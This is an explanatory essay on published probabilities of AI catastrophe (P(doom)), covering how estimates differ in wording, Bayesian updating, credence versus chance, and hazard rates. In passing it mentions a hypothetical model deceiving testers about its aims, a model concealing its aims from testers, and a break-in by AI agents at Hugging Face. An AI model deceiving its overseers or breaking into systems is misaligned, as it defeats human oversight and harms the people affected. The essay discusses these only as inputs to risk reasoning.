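# Are probabilities of AI catastrophe fixed facts or changing beliefs?

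## What do published probabilities of AI catastrophe measure?

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and users of the web forum LessWrong, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several senior scientists began warning publicly of AI's dangers. Company heads, academics and panels of forecasters have since published many estimates, ranging from well under 1% to 99.99%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists several, including the 99.99% from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

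Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to the full post in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September.

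Hubinger's sentence begins with "I personally think", but later coverage tended to drop those words. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) described the probability as something AI "has", and the title of the same web page had a senior official "admitting" it, a verb used for facts. Beneath the headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, the editors of Tom's Hardware compared the figure with the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs, which analysts can check against many past seasons. Other writers changed the content of the claim. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "more than" and added the proviso "without proper safeguards". Even *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticized the number as "a hunch with a percent sign", at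 one point moved the deadline from a decade away to 2030.

Darren Jones, a former minister, soon cited Hubinger's figure in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that called for a multinational treaty on AI, according to the radio station Gaydio. GDN Online described a debate that was moving from whether AI poses such a risk to how big the risk is, though nobody had measured it. Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and did not explain how extinction would happen. Scribner told readers that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calling all such estimates wild guesses. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will assume it is an expert estimate. Inside a laboratory,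 the same 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Different questions under one name

People who publish a P(doom) have often been answering different questions, so a reader has to know which question Hubinger was answering before judging whether his number is right.

In September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his P(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then put 25% on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He did not define the bad outcome or name a deadline, and his two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for anything in between. The figures are hard to read as more than a rough division of the future into two parts.

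A survey from February 2026 gave a more exact deadline. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Disempowerment means roughly that people live on but have lost control of their future. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, so respondents could also count other threats, such as nuclear war. They also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not even be a bad future. Another would not count a world in which considered human preferences still carried great weight.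 People who attend such a meeting have mostly concluded already that the danger is serious, so the median describes their views rather than those of AI researchers in general.

The question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, is much narrower. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) sets a threshold close to extinction. In October 2025, the pooled forecast of 76 people was 2%.

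Forecasting panels usually set a lower threshold, defining an AI catastrophe as an event caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, uses about this threshold, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives its experts' answers separately for slow and rapid AI progress. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports figures for a similar death toll from a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold of a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses even if no one dies. That study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which respondents answer in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

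| Source | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition assumed | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, in Axios | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None stated | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, in Axios | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated | 25% |
| Survey of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None stated | 25% (median) |
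| Metaculus users, on the question by lbiii | October 2025 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | None stated | 2% |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| AI forecasters, in Harford | Autumn 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | None stated | Under 5% |
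| Delphi experts, Saeri and colleagues | June 2026 | Over a million deaths, or over $100 billion lost, among other harms | 2030 | No new action to reduce risk | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The probabilities in the last column are for different outcomes. The safety leaders' 25% is about twelve times the Metaculus users' 2%, and part of that gap is surely real disagreement. But a world in which eight billion people live on under the control of machines would count towards the leaders' figure and not the Metaculus one. Similar probabilities can also be for very different outcomes. Hubinger and the Delphi experts both said "more than 10%", but Hubinger's outcome involves about eight thousand times as many deaths as the minimum needed to meet the experts' definition.

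A forecast's deadline can also depend on when another event happens. The Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) asked whether humans will be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The forecast in October 2025 was again 2%, but it covers the five years after AGI arrives, whereas lbiii's covers everything up to 2100.

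Differences in wording don't explain all of the disagreement between these people. Some of their estimates can still be compared, because one outcome includes another. If AI kills everybody within ten years, it has also killed a tenth of humanity before 2100. Hubinger must therefore also put more than 10% on an AI catastrophe by 2100, probably a good deal more. That is a real disagreement with an expert who says 2%, unless the two expect different rates of progress. Amodei's 25% can't be compared with any other figure in the table in this way.

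### Probability, odds and evidence

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Odds express the same information by comparing the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of p corresponds to odds of p to (1 − p). For example, 50% is 1 to 1, 25% is 1 to 3, 10% is 1 to 9 and 5% is 1 to 19.

The probability of A on the assumption that B happens is a conditional probability, written P(A | B), and a forecast of this form is a conditional forecast. To get the probability that both happen, one multiplies:

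P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Three Metaculus questions show how a conditional probability differs from an unconditional one. Tamay (2018) asked whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, from any cause, and the users' forecast in August 2025 was 35%. A companion question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI, and the forecast in June 2026 was 25%. Multiplying the two gives 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%, for a catastrophe due to AI. A reader who saw the 25% and missed the condition would think such a catastrophe almost three times as likely as the two forecasts imply. A third question asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by at least 95%, and users said 30%. Multiplying again gives 2.6% for an AI catastrophe that severe.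 Different people answered the three questions at different times, so the 2.6% is nobody's actual belief.

Maxwell's added proviso causes the same kind of error. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that proper safeguards will be in place, and that the probability of extinction is 2% with them and 18% without. The two cases are equally likely, so the researcher's overall probability of extinction is their average, 10%. A journalist who reports this as "10% without proper safeguards" understates the risk without them by nearly half. Hubinger attached no such condition, so his number has to include futures in which his own field succeeds as well as those in which it fails.

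"Probability" can mean either a credence or a chance. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A chance belongs to a process in the world and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For example, a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within the hour. Once a tossed coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is no longer a matter of chance, but a person who hasn't looked should still have a credence of one half in heads. When the hand lifts, their credence jumps to 0 or 1, though one half was reasonable given what they knew before.

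Bayes' rule tells a person how to change a credence when evidence arrives. For a claim H and evidence E it reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the credence before the evidence, called the prior, and P(H | E) is the credence after it. The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

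In an example with invented numbers, a person has a prior of 5% that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, which is odds of 1 to 19. Testers then report that a new model deceived them about its aims. The person thinks such a report had a probability of 60% if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if it is not. The Bayes factor is 60/20 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 19 and the credence rises to 3/22, or about 14%.

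Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 possible worlds like this one, 50 end in catastrophe. The bad report appears in 30 of those 50 and in 190 of the other 950. Someone who has heard the report is therefore in one of 220 worlds, 30 of which end in catastrophe.

If the testers had found nothing, the factor would have been 40/80, or one half, and the credence would have dropped to about 2.6%. The new credence also depends heavily on the starting one. The same factor of 3 raises a credence of 50% to 75%, but one of 0.1% only to about 0.3%. Two people can therefore agree about what a test result means and still hold very different credences afterwards, which is one reason published numbers differ so widely among people who read the same papers.

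### Two readings of a number that moves

Suppose that Hubinger writes in 2028 that his figure has risen to 20%. There are two quite different ways to take the news.

One way to read the 10% and the 20% is as two measurements of the same thing, like different half-lives reported by two laboratories for one isotope. On this reading, the danger from AI has a fixed size, and every P(doom) is an estimate of it. Since the danger has not changed, at least one of the two figures was wrong, and a researcher who often revises an estimate looks unreliable. McGreevy's headline fits this reading because it treats the 10% as something AI "has". So does the complaint that experts cannot know what they are talking about if their numbers keep changing.

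The other way to read the figures is as reports of what Hubinger knew when he gave them. A weather forecaster who on Monday gives a 30% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Friday gives 80%, didn't necessarily make a mistake on Monday. More evidence came in, and ignoring it would have been a mistake. Similarly, 10% in 2026 and 20% in 2028 may both be correct. A credence can still be bad if the person overlooked available evidence or drew too strong a conclusion from it, but a change alone doesn't prove that.

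The online betting market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* illustrates the difference between a chance that exists in the world and a degree of belief justified by evidence. Its creator promises to ask experts in 2100 what probability it was correct to assign, in 2023, to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. By then the experts will know that humanity survived, so their own probability for the disaster will be zero, but answering "zero" would miss the point of the question. They might sensibly answer "20%", meaning that a careful person with the evidence of 2023 should have been about that worried. They could also answer "20%" because they believe that the world of 2023 really did contain a one-in-five chance of disaster and that humanity was lucky.

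The danger of an AI catastrophe can itself change, because people are still deciding how to build AI and whether to restrain it, and their decisions affect how likely a disaster is. The contrast between a fixed fact and a changing belief leaves this out. When a person's estimate changes, there are therefore three possible causes.

A person's estimate may change because they have learned something about a danger that was there all along, as in the example of the deceptive model, or because the world has changed. If governments signed the treaty that Jones asked for and it worked, a lower number in 2028 would not mean that the higher number in 2026 had been an error. The Delphi study isolates the effect of different actions, because the experts judged two possible futures on the same evidence. They put 18 of 24 risks above the 10% mark with no action to reduce risk, but only 5 with what the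 University of Queensland (2026) calls pragmatic mitigations.

The remaining possibility is that the question has changed, which is easy to overlook. Shendruk's slip from a decade to 2030 cut the period by more than half but left the 10% unchanged. The period covered by a phrase like "within the next decade" also depends on when it is used. When Hubinger used it in 2026, it meant by 2036, but in 2028 it would mean by 2038. A group's forecast can also change because its membership changes. On the Metaculus question about the cause of a global catastrophe, the forecast fell from 27% with 433 forecasters in October 2025 to 25% with 468 in June 2026, and the newcomers alone might account for the drop.

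Comparing the wording of two estimates shows whether the question changed. It is much harder to tell whether the forecaster learned something new or the world changed, since people mostly learn about changes in the world through evidence of them. Harford suggests that Hubinger's post may have provoked a strong reaction because it followed a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who raised their probability after that break-in might have been learning what AI systems could already do, or reacting to a step that made the world more dangerous, and may well be unable to say which.

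Hubinger hinted at his own case when he wrote that the move towards AI that builds smarter AI "is happening faster than we thought", which compares events with an earlier forecast. If progress had come at the pace he expected, the world would have changed a great deal, but that progress would have given him no reason to change his credence for any fixed date, because he had already taken it into account.

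## Is the uncertainty in the world or in our knowledge?

Credence and chance have shared the name "probability" for more than three hundred years. Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) traces this double meaning to around 1660, and Daston's *The History of Emergences* (2007) retells the argument. Before 1660, a "probable" opinion was one that respected authorities held, while physicians and alchemists read natural things as signs of other things. Once scholars treated such signs as a kind of testimony, evidence came in degrees, and belief could come in degrees to match. Other historians have found similar ideas about evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, so Hacking's date is open to doubt.

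People rarely distinguish the two meanings. Daston's example is a forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. It could mean that the forecasters are 70% sure, that rain fell on 70% of similar days in the past, that it will rain for 70% of the day, or that 70% of forecasters expect rain. The official meaning is closest to the share of similar days with rain. Nobody can calculate such a share for Hubinger's "more than 10%", because there are no similar past decades to count. His figure therefore describes how sure he is, and perhaps also a chance in the world that he is trying to estimate.

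Besides personal confidence and physical chance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists a third concept of probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of who believes it. The creator of the betting market about experts in 2100 had this concept in mind when asking what probability it was correct to assign in 2023.

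Engineers and risk analysts make much the same distinction. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in a process, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and evidence could reduce it. For example, the uncertainty about how a fair die will land is aleatory, but the uncertainty about whether a die is loaded is epistemic. If the uncertainty about AI catastrophe were all aleatory, a P(doom) could be an estimate of something like the bias of a die. If it were all epistemic, the number would describe only what the forecaster knows so far.

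### The line moves with the model

Earthquake specialists have argued about this distinction for decades, because they too must estimate the probability of rare disasters. One committee of specialists recommended that analysts keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty strictly separate when estimating the probability of strong shaking at a site. An American scientific panel reviewed that advice in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* and doubted that there was a unique way to separate the two.

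The panel's main example was a site in the eastern United States, where geologists know little about the faults underground. An analyst can model earthquakes there as points that fall at random over a region at a steady average rate, which makes most of the uncertainty aleatory. Another analyst can model the same region as a set of faults, unknown in number, each with an uncertain position, orientation and state of stress. Most of the uncertainty is then epistemic, because someone could in principle discover these facts about the rock. The average hazard comes out about the same in both models, but the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is very different.

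In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define uncertainty as epistemic if the person making the model sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if that person sees no such way. The label therefore describes the modeller's prospects of reducing the uncertainty as much as it describes nature. The same holds in machine learning, where, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model can show that seemingly irreducible noise has causes researchers can study. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues find existing discussions of the distinction incoherent, and suspect that two categories are too few for all the quantities machine-learning researchers want to describe.

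The distinction is still useful within one agreed model, where it is clear enough and identifies the questions worth researching. But a statement such as "40% of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic" means nothing until the speaker says which model it belongs to.

### Probability without chances

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought it was a mistake to believe that probabilities exist in the world. The statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reprints the 1974 preface in which he wrote that sentence in capitals and compared objective probability to phlogiston, fairies and witches. For de Finetti, people reason with probabilities because they are uncertain, and it makes no difference whether they are uncertain about the future, an unrecorded past or a calculation nobody has done. Someone asked to guess the 2,001st to 3,000th digits of π should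 reason as they would about random digits, even though mathematics fixes every one of them.

The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys disagreed about such cases. He wrote that not knowing the 10,000th digit of the number *e* does not make the probability of a 5 equal to 0.1, because the rules of mathematics already make a 5 either certain or impossible. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who annotated the preface for the blog, sides with de Finetti. He wonders why a person must take all of mathematics into account when guessing a digit but not all of physics when guessing a coin toss.

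Whether a training method gives an AI system the aims its designers intended may be a fact that follows from the method, the data and the design, like a digit that nobody has computed. On Jeffreys' view, it would be improper to assign 20% to such a fact if it were purely mathematical, while de Finetti would accept 20% as a description of a researcher's belief. De Finetti has the stronger argument, because a researcher has to decide what to do before the calculation is finished, and knowing that the probability is "either 0 or 1" doesn't help with that decision.

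When de Finetti said that probability does not exist, he did not mean that probabilities are worthless. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, remarks that few sentences in the philosophy of probability have caused more confusion. But de Finetti still had to explain what statisticians find out when they toss a bent coin many times and report its chance of heads. Different statisticians get nearly the same answer, even though, in his view, the coin has no such chance.

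De Finetti's answer starts from a property of a person's opinions. A person treats a series of tosses as exchangeable if the order of results makes no difference to how probable they find it. Heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads must all be equally probable in their eyes. De Finetti proved that anyone who holds this attitude towards a series that could go on for ever has exactly the credences of someone who believes the following: the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, p, and once p is given, the tosses are independent. In symbols, for any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads,

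P(sequence) = the average of pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, weighted by the person's credences about p

This result is de Finetti's representation theorem. The person need not believe in chances, but will learn from experience as if the coin had an unknown chance p of landing heads. Suppose they begin by treating every value of p as equally likely. Their credence in heads on the next toss is then (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). It starts at 50%, rises to 75% after 8 heads in 10 tosses, and is about 79% after 80 heads in 100. Another person with different starting opinions will end up close to the same figure after enough tosses, provided they did not rule it out at the start. This agreement makes a coin's bias look like a measured constant. In Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti describes the theorem as a bridge between his approach and the older one.

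### An event with no series

An AI catastrophe will either happen before 2100 or not, and the century will happen only once. There are therefore no repeated trials whose results could bring different people's opinions closer together.

The obvious substitute series is the AI models that companies have already released. If 200 models in a row have caused no catastrophe, the formula above gives the next one a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5%. But the formula assumes that the order of the models is irrelevant, which hardly anyone who worries about AI believes. Later models are more capable than earlier ones and have wider access to computers and money. A person who expects the danger to come from capability will regard a harmless chatbot from 2020 as weak evidence about a system that can do most human work. Past technologies are another possible series, but much of the dispute between the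 two sides is about whether AI belongs in it.

Exchangeability is a judgement that people bring to the evidence. Nearly everyone makes the same judgement about coin tosses, but people make different ones about AI. As a result, differences in starting credences that would fade after a hundred coin tosses can persist through years of reading the same material about AI.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, agreed with de Finetti that credence is real and important, but held that science needs chance as well. For Lewis, a radioactive atom would have its chance of decaying this year even if no other atom like it existed. On this view, the lack of repetitions limits what people can learn about a one-off event's chance, but doesn't show that the event has none. Still, physicists know the atom's chance because they have observed vast numbers of similar atoms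 and have a theory that covers them all. Nobody has such a theory for the arrival of powerful AI.

### What a known chance requires

Lewis connected the two concepts with a rule that he named the Principal Principle. Let A be some outcome, X the claim that the chance of A is x, and E the rest of a person's evidence. A reasonable person's credence C should satisfy

C(A | X and E) = x

Anyone who is sure that the chance of an outcome is x should believe in that outcome to degree x. This holds only if their other evidence is what Lewis calls admissible, meaning that it gives information about the outcome only by giving information about its chance.

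Lewis illustrates this with a short questionnaire about a coin. A person who is sure that the chance of heads is 50% should have a credence of 50% that the coin will land heads. The person then learns that the coin has an off-centre weight and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If they are still sure that the chance is 50%, which Lewis grants might be unreasonable, their credence should stay at 50%, because such evidence matters only for what it reveals about the chance. But if a reliable witness reports after the toss that the coin landed heads, their credence should rise to nearly 100%, whatever the chance was beforehand.

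Usually a person does not know the chance. In Lewis's last case someone gives 27% credence to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35% and 51% to a chance of 80%. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

A person can reasonably hold a credence of 62% while being certain that the objective chance is not 62%. Similarly, someone could publish a P(doom) of 10% without believing that the objective chance of disaster is one in ten.

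Lewis also held that chances can change over time. In his example, a person enters a labyrinth at 11:00, tossing a coin at each fork, with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 they have strayed and the chance has fallen to 26%. Luck then raises it to 78% by 11:45, and when they reach the centre at 11:49 it becomes 100% and stays there. Each figure was correct at its time. Even someone who believes in objective chance should therefore expect the chance of an AI catastrophe to shift as events unfold.

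Lewis hoped that such chances depend only on particular events, so that they might summarise the overall pattern of what happens. This leads to a problem called undermining. A coin with a 50% chance of heads has a tiny chance of landing heads on every future toss. If it did, the overall pattern would make the chance of heads far higher than 50%, so the claim that the chance is 50% would both allow that future and rule it out. Bostrom, in *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, recalls that the problem seemed nearly fatal until Lewis and others amended the principle in 1994. The amended principle lets an unrepeated event have a chance, but the chance has to come from general laws that cover the event, and AI forecasters lack such laws.

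### Alignment as hard or easy

The weighted average of possible chances is easiest to see in a small model of AI risk with invented numbers. A researcher believes that aligning advanced AI is either hard or easy. They give 20% credence to "hard", in which case the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and 80% credence to "easy", in which case the chance is 1%. Their overall credence in a catastrophe is

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.108

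or 10.8%. The researcher doesn't believe that the chance is 10.8%. They are sure that it is either far higher or far lower.

To find how much of the uncertainty is of each kind, write 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for none. The variance of that outcome is its average squared distance from the expected value, and for an event of probability p it equals p × (1 − p). It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Here the total is

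0.108 × 0.892 = 0.0963

By a theorem known as the law of total variance, this total is the sum of two parts. The aleatory part is the variance that would be left, on average, if the researcher knew whether alignment was hard:

0.20 × (0.50 × 0.50) + 0.80 × (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0579

The epistemic part is the variance of the two possible chances around their average:

0.20 × (0.50 − 0.108)² + 0.80 × (0.01 − 0.108)² = 0.0384

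Ignorance about the difficulty of alignment accounts for about 40% of the variance. Learning how difficult it is would remove that share on average, but not in every case. A researcher who learned that alignment was hard would put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, with a variance of 0.25, and would be *less* sure of the outcome than before.

A second researcher might be certain that the chance of catastrophe is exactly 10.8%, as one might be about a well-tested lottery. This researcher publishes the same figure and has the same total variance, all of it aleatory. Newspaper readers who saw only the two figures could not tell them apart, but the two researchers would respond differently to evidence. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is four times as probable if alignment is hard as it is if alignment is easy. For the first researcher, the odds that alignment is hard rise from 1:4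 to 1:1, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 10.8% to 25.5%. The second researcher is already certain of the chance and stays at 10.8%. Lewis borrowed the word "resilient" for credences that hold steady in this way.

It also matters when there is more than one occasion for disaster. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, which analysts may miss if they treat all uncertainty as chance. Let two laboratories each build a powerful system, and let the figures above apply to each system separately. If the chance is known to be 10.8% and the two outcomes are independent, the probability that both systems cause a catastrophe is 0.108 × 0.108, or 1.2%. In the hard-or-easy model it is

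0.20 × 0.50² + 0.80 × 0.01² = 0.050

or 5%, more than four times as much, because if alignment is hard it is hard for both laboratories. The outcome at one laboratory also becomes evidence about the other. If the first system proves safe, the probability for the second falls to 6.5%, and if the first causes a catastrophe, it rises to 46%. With a known chance it would stay at 10.8% either way.

The split between chance and ignorance can change while the researcher's overall probability of catastrophe stays the same. Suppose the 50% in the hard case reflects ignorance about whether a certain method for detecting deception works on very capable systems. If alignment is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the method works and 90% if it fails. The researcher thinks these are equally likely, so the average in the hard case is still 50% and the overall figure is still 10.8%. But some of the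 uncertainty treated as chance in the simpler model now counts as ignorance.

| Model | Possible chances of catastrophe, with the credence in each | Overall credence | Aleatory variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chance | 10.8% (certain) | 10.8% | 0.0963 | 0 |
| Alignment is hard or easy | 50% (credence 20%), 1% (80%) | 10.8% | 0.0579 | 0.0384 |
| The same, with the detection method added | 90% (credence 10%), 10% (10%), 1% (80%) | 10.8% | 0.0259 | 0.0704 |
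| Every relevant cause included | 100% (credence 10.8%), 0% (89.2%) | 10.8% | 0 | 0.0963 |

This example illustrates the earthquake panel's point. The epistemic share of the uncertainty grows from zero to 40%, then 73%, then 100%, while the overall probability stays the same.

The researcher may have drawn up the wrong list of possibilities, a weakness that all four rows share and no variance can measure. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats this as a separate category, ontological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a model's variables and categories are adequate. For example, catastrophe might come from well-aligned systems that obey a malicious owner, in which case the difficulty of alignment would not be the main question. The researcher can add a row for "something else", but has no good way to decide what probability to give it.

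### Settled facts, accidents and choices

A single question can involve different kinds of uncertainty. Before President Obama ordered the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan, his advisers did not know whether Osama bin Laden was inside. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) class that question as mainly epistemic, because he either was or wasn't there. They class the raid's propensity to succeed as mainly aleatory, but add that whether it would succeed involved both kinds, since even the best-executed raid would fail if bin Laden were elsewhere.

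Some parts of the risk from AI are like the compound, in that the answers are already settled but no one knows them yet. There is already a fact about whether a model in use today conceals its aims from testers, and probably also about whether a given training method would produce safe behaviour in a much more capable system of a given design. How hard alignment is in general is a little less settled, because it depends partly on what sort of AI people go on to build. For any one design, though, the difficulty is a fact that research can uncover.

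Accidents are more like the raid. Whether an engineer looks at the right log file on the right day, or whether two faults occur in the same hour, may be as close to random as anything in human affairs, and so may much of the timing. But some of the uncertainty is still epistemic. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of false alarms in an attack-detection system. Experiments can narrow down how often these alarms occur, but the timing of the next one remains random. Analysts of AI accidents face the same mixture with less data, because nobody has a long record of near-disasters from which to estimate a rate.

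Similarly, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* explains that the wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from records, so their knowledge of that randomness is imperfect. The 50% in the hard-alignment case is a much weaker estimate than a wind load. The calculation uses it as if it were a chance, but it is the researcher's judgement.

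Choices that people have not yet made fit neither category well. Whether governments will sign a treaty on AI is unsettled, but a minister who is about to sign does not regard the signature as a matter of chance. An outside forecaster can still assign a probability to the signing, and has to include it in an overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

### If the future is already determined

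A determinist will object that this distinction isn't real. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the exact state of the world today already fixes whether an AI catastrophe happens before 2100. The engineer's glance at the log file is as settled as the digits of π. The chance of catastrophe is then either 0 or 1, only the last row of the table is accurate, and every figure in between measures ignorance. The earthquake panel came close to this view about its own field when it found it reasonable to treat the probabilities in seismic models as the analyst's uncertainty about the actual state of the earth, not as randomness in the rock.

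One reply is that the laws of physics may not be deterministic. Loewer, a philosopher of physics, describes a version of quantum mechanics in which a system's wave function has some chance of collapsing into a narrower one at each moment, so the laws give chances for different futures. Lewis thought that even a coin toss might involve real chance, because air resistance depends in part on chemical bonds that form and break at random. If so, random small events could make large events slightly random too. But a forecaster can't derive the probability of a laboratory accident from the collapse of wave functions.

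The more useful reply is to accept determinism and treat chance as relative to a level of description. Lewis explains how this can work, using a construction by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. We divide all the ways the world could be into groups that agree on certain facts, and find the group that contains the actual world. The chance is then the credence a reasonable person would have if they knew only that the world was in that group. People can be wrong about this number because it depends on which group the actual world is in, not on anyone's opinion.

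The possible worlds in each of Lewis's groups share the whole of history up to a given time and the laws of chance. If those laws are deterministic, every probability is 0 or 1. Coarser groups allow probabilities in between, even in a deterministic world. For example, if the worlds in a group share the shape of a coin and the style of the toss, but not the position of each air molecule, the probability of heads is one half. Physicists do something similar when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. De Finetti remarked that whether the gas's molecules really move at random makes no difference to anyone's probabilities.

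For AI, the groups might be defined by how hard alignment is, which safeguards the laboratories use and how fast they are moving, leaving out smaller details. The 50% in the example would then be a chance at that level of detail. But different people must have the same credence once they know the group, or the construction yields a separate number for each person. In Lewis's theory, all reasonable people agree given the complete history and the laws of chance, and they also agree in the case of the coin. Two experts who both learned that alignment was hard, and knew every safeguard in use, might still put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and 80%, and nobody could show that either was being unreasonable. Defenders of a chance of AI catastrophe can say what kind of thing it would be, but they have not shown that the coarse facts about AI fix a single value for it.

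Determinism also matters less in practice than the objection suggests. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition depends on what a modeller can foresee learning, and a fact that nobody could discover before the deadline leaves a forecaster in the same position as a random event would. The hour of a future accident is such a fact, even if physics has already fixed it. Researchers can already investigate how well today's alignment methods work, however, so a forecaster whose probability depends on the answer should expect that probability to change.

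## Do published estimates assume that the risk stays constant?

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10% within the next decade" is a total for ten years. It is consistent with equal risk every year, or with nearly all the risk coming in the last two or three. An estimate made in 2030 would be quite different under these two patterns.

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it h, and suppose that it is the same every year. The probability of getting through one year safely is then 1 − h. For two years it is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and for T years it is (1 − h)ᵀ. In all other cases the event happens at some point, so

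P(event within T years) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

A constant risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over ten years and 53% over 75 years. Adding up the yearly figures would give 10% and 75%, both too high, because a later year's risk matters only if no catastrophe has happened before then.

A danger is stationary if the probabilities that govern it stay the same over time. If Hubinger thought the danger from AI was stationary, his 10% within ten years would imply a hazard of 1.05% a year, and he would have to put more than 1% on extinction within twelve months of his post. But he considers the current risk low, as Maxwell also reported, so most of his 10% must belong to later years. For example, if the hazard were 0.1% in each of the first five years, it would have to be about 2% in each of the other five to reach the same total.

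### Safe years and fixed deadlines

Suppose someone believes the hazard is 1% a year until the end of 2050 and zero afterwards, perhaps because they expect people to have either mastered AI or given it up by then. At the start of 2027, with 24 years of risk ahead, their probability of a catastrophe is 21.4%. If no catastrophe occurs, it falls to 13.1% by the start of 2037, 3.9% by the start of 2047 and zero by the start of 2051.

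This person's estimate fell only because fewer dangerous years remained. They considered 2049 exactly as dangerous as 2027, and all they learned about AI in those years was that it had not yet caused a catastrophe.

An estimate with a fixed deadline can therefore stay the same while the forecaster becomes more worried. Someone who says "10% by 2050" at the start of 2027 implies an average hazard of 0.44% a year. Repeating it at the start of 2040 implies 0.95% a year. With a moving window, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% a year could say "9.6% within the next decade" every January until 2041 without changing their view of the danger.

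### Learning an unknown rate by surviving

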